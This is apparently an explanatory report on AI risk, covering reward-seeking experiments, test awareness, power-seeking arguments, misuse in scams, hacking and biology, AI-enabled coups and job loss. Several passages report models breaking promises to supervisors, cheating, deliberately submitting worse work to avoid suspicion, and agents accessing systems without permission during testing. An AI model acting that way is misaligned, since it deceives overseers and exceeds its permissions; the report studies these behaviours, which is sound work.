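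Ordinary training may also instil good conduct. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations about health, law, science and other subjects, and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model then did better on most of a set of more than 50 separate tests of good behaviour. It is still unclear whether a model that does well on such tests has learned to be honest or to give the answers that test writers want.

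### Whether models learn to please their graders

During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the developers' aims. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They changed what a model believed the grader wanted and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

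They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, without any safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. Neither style is better, so the experiment measures whose preference the model follows:

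$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers double}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers single})$$

Each rate is the share of answers that use double quotation marks. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. An earlier version of the experiment failed because the documents covered only one party's preference, and models generalized it to everyone else.

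Højmark and colleagues averaged the results for three such choices of style over 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the choice was between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law, the results changed much less.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

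| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task didn't make the model dishonest. The other documents changed its behaviour by teaching it that honesty would be rewarded.

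The method also gave correct results on models whose habits Højmark and colleagues already knew. One was an open model that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, to develop the habit. The o3 experiment is good evidence about one training run, but until someone finds out why Olmo differed, it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

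Researchers are also trying to explain why such a habit would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward.

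A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts at tasks during training, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can help in 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can help in only 100. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly showed that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed rises roughly as a power of how rare it is initially.

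But doing what the user intended also works on every kind of task, so a variety of tasks should favour that too. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when graders reward something users wouldn't want. Better graders should therefore help, though they would have to be right about tasks that developers find hard to judge.

The o3 experiment supports the second premise more than the third, because a model that seeks reward does not necessarily seek power, and breaking a promise in a coding exercise falls far short of a takeover. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could just as plausibly produce other motives close to reward-seeking, which a test for reward-seeking alone might miss.

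### What artificial tests can show

Experiments like the one with o3 can show that a behaviour is possible and what makes it more or less common, but not how often it occurs in everyday use, because researchers design the situations to bring it out. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the public version of o3 had been through safety training.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness among the preconditions for the argument, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Højmark and colleagues found that some models sided with the user because they took the conflict between grader and user for a trap. If a model knew it was being tested, a good result is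 less reassuring. A bad result may also be less alarming, because a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it wouldn't do elsewhere.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even when the model notices nothing. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* realistic tests, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes 300 tests without failing could still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail almost 10,000 times daily.

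For the same reason, a fall in detected cheating is hard to interpret. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of its standard setups, it detected more cheating than in any other public model. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers may have largely fixed the problem, or models may have become better at hiding it. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To tell real improvement from concealment, evaluators could plant opportunities to cheat in places where they are certain to detect any cheating.

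### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it play more and better chess. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot waiter: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means, or instruments.

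In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun reply that AI won't have people's evolved drive to survive and dominate unless somebody builds it in. But Omohundro's robot could resist being switched off without that drive, as long as it can make plans that take its off switch into account. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so it will never try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

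Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a very simple case, a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one that best serves its goal, staying on is the better choice with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine outcomes to choose from, that is 90%.

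J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim more generally in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), again for goals picked at random. Rational agents were biased towards preserving their goals, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices for later. But Gallow found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give at most weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. David Thorstad likewise argues, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), that theorems like Turner's don't establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity.

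An AI that finds power useful won't necessarily try to take it from everyone else. More money would help most people with most of their goals, but few rob banks, because robbery is risky and there are easier ways to get money. An AI with modest goals, or with little chance of winning a conflict, would have similar reasons to cooperate. But those reasons could weaken as its abilities grow. Carlsmith warns that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years and stop only when seeking power was worth the risk.

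Developers don't pick goals at random either, which makes Turner's theorem less applicable but doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A company may ask an AI to beat its competitors, and an army may ask one to win a war. Money, computers and continued operation help with both. The third premise is therefore most convincing for the ambitious goals that people are likely to give AI on purpose.

### Room to act and time to correct

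In 2021, Carlsmith estimated an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and are strategically aware, assuming such systems were possible. The main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do most jobs just as well. The spread of AI agents since then has made that less likely. An agent saves its owner more time if it doesn't stop to ask permission, so companies have a reason to let agents do more on their own.

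The people who make that choice may not be the ones harmed if it goes wrong. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but considered developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. The fourth premise can hold even if some developers are cautious. Carlsmith expects cautious companies to face pressure to follow if less cautious ones profit from deploying risky systems.

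It is harder to judge whether people would correct such a system in time. Weak systems tend to misbehave in ways that people notice, and Carlsmith calls these early failures "warning shots". The Hugging Face break-in was one, and OpenAI had received warnings before it happened. About two months earlier, an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools didn't work.

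OpenAI says the models were trying to complete the tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to difficult tasks that had no safe exit. The third premise predicts this kind of behaviour, in which a system gains access it shouldn't have because the access helps with an ordinary task. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that the models sought power for its own sake.

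People eventually corrected the problem. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed a model's release, and US state officials began asking questions. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The incident is evidence that developers can miss warnings, but also that they can recover from a failure of this size.

Carlsmith gives three reasons why warnings might not be enough next time. Developers may suppress the behaviour without fixing its cause, for example by punishing a model for lying, which teaches it to tell only lies that nobody can detect. More capable systems may give fewer warnings, because they can better predict when people would catch them. And some developers may continue despite the warnings, as countries kept burning coal and oil after scientists agreed that the climate was warming.

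Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first AI system able to overpower humanity will also be the first real test of whether people can control one, and that there will be no second attempt. Their argument is most persuasive if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one jump. Carlsmith doesn't assume a jump, and lists obstacles that a power-seeking system would face, such as having to get enough money and computers without anyone noticing. If systems become dangerous more slowly, people could learn from many partial failures, though they would have less time to learn if AI sped up AI research.

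Russell proposes making AI systems unsure of what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Suppose an AI is considering an action whose value to people, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If the person allows the action only when it would do good, waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0)$$

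If the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting immediately has an expected value of 2, switching off has a value of 0, and waiting has an expected value of 6. But the reason to wait disappears if the AI is certain that it knows best, and weakens if people often make bad decisions. Developers would also have to train a system that really reasons this way, which raises the second premise again.

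### Multiplying the premises

All five premises have to be true for this argument to work, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

At 90% each, it is 59%. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

However, the premises aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI is extremely hard to control, in which case all five premises are certain. Otherwise, each has an independent 60% chance. Every premise is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true rises to

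$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6^5 \approx 54\%$$

Dependence between the premises can also lower the chance that all five are true. If AI systems openly try to seize resources, governments may shut them down sooner, so the third premise can make the fifth less likely. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and we don't know how they are related, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

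Carlsmith handles this problem by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, which makes it correct to multiply them. The first three estimates were 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. The overall estimate was about 5%, so the other three premises together must have come to roughly 24%. If we now treat the first two as certain and leave the rest alone, the total is

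$$0.4 \times 0.24 \approx 10\%$$

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Leaving the other numbers unchanged is questionable, though, because if powerful AI arrives decades before 2070, developers will have had less time to learn how to control it than Carlsmith allowed for in the original estimate of 40%.

People may also find it hard to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have all come true. Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into enough steps. Someone who never gives a single step more than 80% will give the conclusion at most 33% with five steps but at most 11% with ten, even if the underlying argument is the same. As a partial check, Carlsmith also worked through the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of the chance that things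 go well.

Multiplying the premises also covers only one route to disaster. A company might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, for example, even if nobody had a strong commercial reason to. If the five premises have a 33% chance of all being true, and there is an independent 10% chance of losing control in some other way, the total is

$$1 - (1 - 0.33) \times (1 - 0.10) \approx 40\%$$

For this reason, Carlsmith describes the original 5% as a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The arithmetic is most useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who puts the overall risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% may agree about what AI will be able to do and differ only on whether people will correct it in time.

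### Losing control without a hostile system

People could also lose control even if no AI system tried to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need people to work and pay tax. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national output has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

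If AI did most work better and more cheaply, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to reverse these changes.

People could lose control over AI systems without anyone intending it. Suppose two companies use the same AI to choose suppliers and set prices, and only one has managers who check every decision. If the AI is usually right, the company that checks will be slower and have higher costs. Its managers can stop checking or lose customers to the other company. Either way, people make fewer of the decisions.

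Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may even get richer, but they have less and less say in how the economy uses its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity, so people might not resist it while they still could.

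This argument doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power, so Gallow's objection doesn't apply, but it makes other assumptions that are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might cause unrest, or a political backlash that halts investment in AI long before people become powerless. People who see AI as a normal technology that spreads slowly would also doubt that it will replace human work so completely.

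Another objection is that people don't need a job to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote and own property, and governments in many democracies take great care not to upset them. Citizens could vote to tax AI profits and share the money. But today's pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and those workers expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has existed in which hardly anyone's work was needed, so nobody knows whether the right to vote would be enough to preserve people's influence.

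Better control of individual AI systems wouldn't solve this problem, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, because a perfectly obedient AI would still help its owner replace human staff.

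## Harm by the people who use or own AI

An AI system that always followed instructions could still be dangerous, because some people would tell it to do harm. More Americans fear this kind of misuse than fear AI acting by itself, by 52% to 33% in Quinnipiac's poll. Criminals may use AI to cheat people, attackers may use it to break into computer networks or make weapons, and companies or governments may use it to gain power over everyone else.

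A harmful act usually takes money, skill and the help of other people, and AI can reduce the need for all three. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI is highly likely to make hostile people faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but unlikely to change what they want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

A fall in cost matters most when it takes an act past the point where it pays. If a victim pays up with probability *p*, the scammer gains *G* from each victim who pays, and each attempt costs *c*, scamming is profitable on average when

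$$p \times G > c$$

AI can make a scam profitable by lowering the cost of each call, even if it is no more convincing than a human caller. Suppose one in 1,000 people who get a call from a fake grandchild sends $5,000, so each call brings in $5 on average. If a person makes the calls and their time costs $10 per call, the scam loses money. If a language model with a cloned voice makes them for 20 cents each, the scammer earns an average of $4.80 per call and has a reason to make millions of them.

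### Scams and cloned voices

The FBI's annual report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI describes scammers using AI to make fake social media profiles, identity documents, cloned voices, and videos of public figures or the victim's relatives. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to all cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the FBI's report. The FBI received just over a million complaints, and people over 60 lost about $7.7 billion, 37% more than a year earlier, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

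The share of losses that the FBI could link to AI was therefore

$$\frac{0.893}{21} \approx 4.3\%$$

Annual losses rose by more than $10 billion between 2022 and 2025. AI-linked scams would account for only about a twelfth of that rise, even if none of them would have happened without AI.

The 4.3% figure is probably too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI warned it might be an undercount, and victims who still believe that a cloned voice was real have no reason to mention AI. But the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI, so the figure might also include frauds that didn't use it, such as selling shares in a fake AI company.

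Losses in AI-linked complaints averaged about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million lost in AI-linked complaints, and people tend to lose large sums in those scams however the scammer finds them, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer takes.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect much larger losses, and many named AI-enabled deception as a main cause. If AI progress is rapid, they see a one-in-four chance that Americans will report losing $93 billion or more in 2031. But their median forecasts imply that about half of the increase they expect with rapid progress would happen even if progress were slow.

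These figures cover only money, so they leave out, for example, the harm done by fabricated sexual images of real people or by a fake recording of a candidate released the day before an election.

### Breaking into computer networks

Hacking has quickly become easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a much harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in.

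OpenAI's two newest models broke into it anyway, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
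| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $11 an hour ($168 for 15.4 hours), far less than a company would pay a security expert. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, none of which it had seen in its earlier simulations.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't show that an OpenAI customer could break into a well-run bank for $168.

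Twelve successes in twelve attempts on one network are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. That rate would be alarming in a safety test, where a single failure may be a disaster, but it would hardly deter a criminal, who can pay another $168 and try again.

Attackers are already using weaker tools. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, but gave no figure. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses. These agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The attacks exploited no new kind of weakness, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though that would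 change if someone designed quieter ones.

### Whether defenders gain as much

AI that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, and software companies have used it that way. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. He still warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). His warning is based on flaws that organisations have tolerated for years because nobody had time to find and exploit them all.

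Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the argument. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback when a break-in works, but a defender's AI often gets no clear sign of success, because an uneventful day may mean that the defences held or that nobody attacked. Mistakes are also worse for defenders, because a faulty fix can shut down the company it was supposed to protect, while a failed attack usually leaves the attacker free to try again. Defenders, unlike attackers, therefore need a person to approve each step.

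This argument is strong for defences that act on live systems, but weaker for software that developers can repair before they release it. A developer's AI can attack a test copy as often as it likes, and it gets the same clear signal of success as an attacker. One repair can then protect every customer who installs it. The organisations most at risk are those that install updates late or run old software that nobody repairs any more, which may include hospitals and small local councils. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate and attacks had not risen to match. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise, so any early lead the defenders had may have been short.

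### Help with dangerous biology

A computer network can be restored from a backup, but people killed by a disease can't, which is why specialists worry so much about biological weapons. Their concern is mainly that AI could give dangerous skills to people who lack them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could, that one in 10,000 has the skill, and that the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, the expected number with both is

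$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.8$$

If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the number would be 80, although nobody had become any more malicious.

AI had little effect in the best test so far of whether it helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of tasks. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

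Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did get somewhat further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may slightly reduce a novice's chances or more than double them.

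AI helped much more with biology problems that required no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems of this kind. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

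Making a weapon requires practical skill, which researchers call tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words. Many people find this reassuring, since a chatbot cannot do the lab work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard and that security specialists rely on it too much. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent biological attacks, so they may be inclined to take the danger seriously, but some evidence now supports them.

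In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations that novices in the laboratory trial had with AI. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, which explains some of the failures that others had attributed to poor manual skill. This matters because better models can correct bad advice but can't improve a novice's manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a new trial could find a larger effect, but that is a prediction, and a novice with perfect advice might still fail at the bench.

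Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* linked a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success to a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably expected the danger to rise less than the success rate because novices would still face other obstacles, such as getting materials or avoiding the police. Doubling the chance of a pandemic would still be very bad.

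### Rulers who need fewer helpers

A society's police and courts can act against a scammer or a hacker, but someone who dominates the society can control those institutions, so there may be nobody left to undo the harm. The experts in the Delphi study ranked this kind of centralised power among the most severe risks they considered.

AI could also remove rulers' need for other people's cooperation, which has always limited their power. David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that because the governed are always stronger, those who govern them "have nothing to support them but opinion". Even a tyrant who rules by terror has to persuade his guards to carry out his orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

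Suppose an illegal order needs a number of helpers, *n*, and each has an independent chance, *r*, of refusing or warning someone. The chance that everybody goes along with it is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If each helper has a 10% chance of refusing (*r* = 10%), 20 helpers will all obey about 12% of the time, and three helpers will all obey about 73% of the time. A ruler who replaces 17 of the 20 with obedient machines is therefore about six times as likely to succeed. The real difference may be smaller, because rulers choose helpers for their loyalty and people often obey when they see others obeying. Stalin, for example, never ran short of helpers. But helpers' refusals have stopped rulers often enough that losing this check would matter.

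Domination differs from fraud and hacking because AI can remove people who could have refused to take part. AI saves a scammer the wages of a call centre, but it can also save a ruler from needing soldiers who can decline to fire, officials who can leak a document, and workers who can strike. Here somebody wants to weaken these people, whereas the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could do so without anyone planning it.

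Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could have AI systems built that obey one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup. The secret loyalty is especially worrying because, as the o3 experiments showed, finding out what goals a model is really pursuing takes a lot of work.

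Machines could also restore the check if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders inspect the training. A robot soldier that would never fire on a peaceful crowd might be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training can change it, so the protection would be only as strong as the rules about who may do that.

Nobody can run an army or a tax office with AI alone in 2026, and machines need people to build, power and repair them. The fear that AI will replace the people who do this work is therefore mostly about later systems. Surveillance doesn't require those systems, because a language model can already read every message and transcribe every call. Recording people has long been cheap, but paying people to listen was expensive. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million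 people, but could still follow only a small part of what was said.

A system that looked for protest organisers would make many mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 of those 16 million people is organising a protest, and the system correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. It will find nearly all of the 1,600 organisers, but it will also flag about 160,000 other people, so only about one suspect in 100 will be an organiser. This would be almost useless to a police force that had to prove its cases in court, though a dictator who wanted everyone to be afraid of complaining might accept the errors.

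Experts see such an outcome as possible rather than likely. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw a 25% chance that two of today's large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that three or more will. Without that assumption, the experts expected roughly no change.

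Private companies could also gain this kind of power, though so far governments have been able to overrule them. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended every foreign national's access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That may reassure people who fear AI companies, but it also meant that a business in Brazil or Poland that depended on one of the models lost it because of a government its owners couldn't vote for.

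### Whether open models spread power

One answer to the fear of domination is to give everyone the technology. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models, and no company or government can take away their access. If a city's newspapers, opposition parties and small firms all have capable AI, one group will find it harder to control the rest.

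Open models also help criminals, because no company can monitor a copy on a private computer or refuse a request, and users can often train the safeguards away. The NCSC named "cheap, capable open models" as one reason for the rise in attacks, alongside illegal resellers of access to closed models. Open models therefore reduce the danger from AI's owners but increase the danger from its users, and a person's view of them may depend on which seems worse.

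Open models also spread power less evenly than their supporters hope. Two people may have the same weights, but one has a laptop and the other has a data centre that can run a million copies of the model. The laptop may be enough to steal from a pensioner, but it won't do much to counter the power of a state or company with the data centre.

The delay before open models catch up gives defenders some time. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, and AISI found a narrower gap in later tests. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, and the gap is eight months, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be freely available by the summer of 2027, with no enforceable safeguards. Defenders would have until then to use closed models to find and fix the vulnerabilities that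 open ones could exploit.

### Distrust of companies and of government

How much people fear the power that AI gives its owners depends on how much they trust those owners. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

Four months earlier, CBS News (2026) had asked 2,064 adults what uses of AI they thought AI companies were trying to encourage. Of these, 78% said "Give themselves more power" and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, and 68% said they wanted to make people's tasks easier, so most Americans don't see the companies as purely selfish. The poll also didn't measure how much power people had in mind. Respondents could have been thinking only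 of the additional customers and influence that nearly every company wants.

Many people also doubt that the government will manage AI well. 67% of respondents told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly would not make sure that AI is used appropriately, including 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. The parties were much closer in their views of companies, with 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans saying that companies want more power for themselves.

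Doubts about government may partly reflect who holds office. Late in 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after a Republican president had taken over, Rutgers found that 56% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats were confident, while the national figure had barely changed. AI had changed in the same way for both parties, so the simplest explanation is that people trust powerful technology more when their own party is in power, though the companies' relations with the new administration may also have contributed.

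Most Americans want strict regulation of AI despite distrust of government. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation, including majorities of both parties, and 25% wanted as little regulation as possible. Support was higher when Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed development, with 86% in favour and 9% against. The word "independent" may account for some of that support, because the question didn't specify who would set the standards, and people who trust neither the companies nor the government could imagine someone else doing it.

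## Disruption of work, trust and social life

AI could do a lot of harm even if every system worked as intended and nobody used one maliciously. People fear the combined effect of millions of ordinary choices, such as a firm leaving a clerk's post empty because software can do the work, or a student asking a chatbot for the answer to a homework question.

Job loss is the most widespread fear of this kind. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

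Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew's figure for twenty years was lower, but Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 14% did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 83% expected fewer jobs. YouGov found a lower figure, 63%, in February 2026, with no significant change since the previous September.

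Many people think AI is already hurting the job market. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States, while 21% said it helps. None of these polls asked how many jobs would be lost, so they group people who expect 1% of jobs to disappear with people who expect half to disappear.

### When cheaper work means fewer workers

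AI can do most of a job without reducing the number of people who have it. Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI takes over six of them at no cost. Each bookkeeper can spend the whole week on the other four and produce 2.5 times as much. If wages are the firm's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the saving, the price of bookkeeping falls by 60%.

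What happens to employment then depends on how much more bookkeeping customers buy at the lower price. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant, *ε*, sales grow to 0.4<sup>−*ε*</sup> times their old level. Each unit now takes only 0.4 times as much labour, so employment changes to this multiple of its old level:

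$$0.4 \times 0.4^{-\varepsilon} = 0.4^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

With an elasticity of 1, sales rise to 2.5 times their old level and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 58%, and employment falls to about 63% of its old level. With an elasticity of 2, employment grows to 2.5 times its old level.

The same technology could therefore shrink one occupation by a third and more than double another. A small shop needs only one set of accounts however cheap they become, so its demand for bookkeeping probably won't rise much. Demand for software could rise far more, because people want many programs that they can't afford to commission.

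If the firm has few competitors, it may keep its old price. Sales then stay flat, employment falls to 40% of its former level, and the owners keep the whole saving. Even if employment holds steady, a bookkeeper whose best skills were in the six lost tasks may be worse off.

### What has happened to jobs so far

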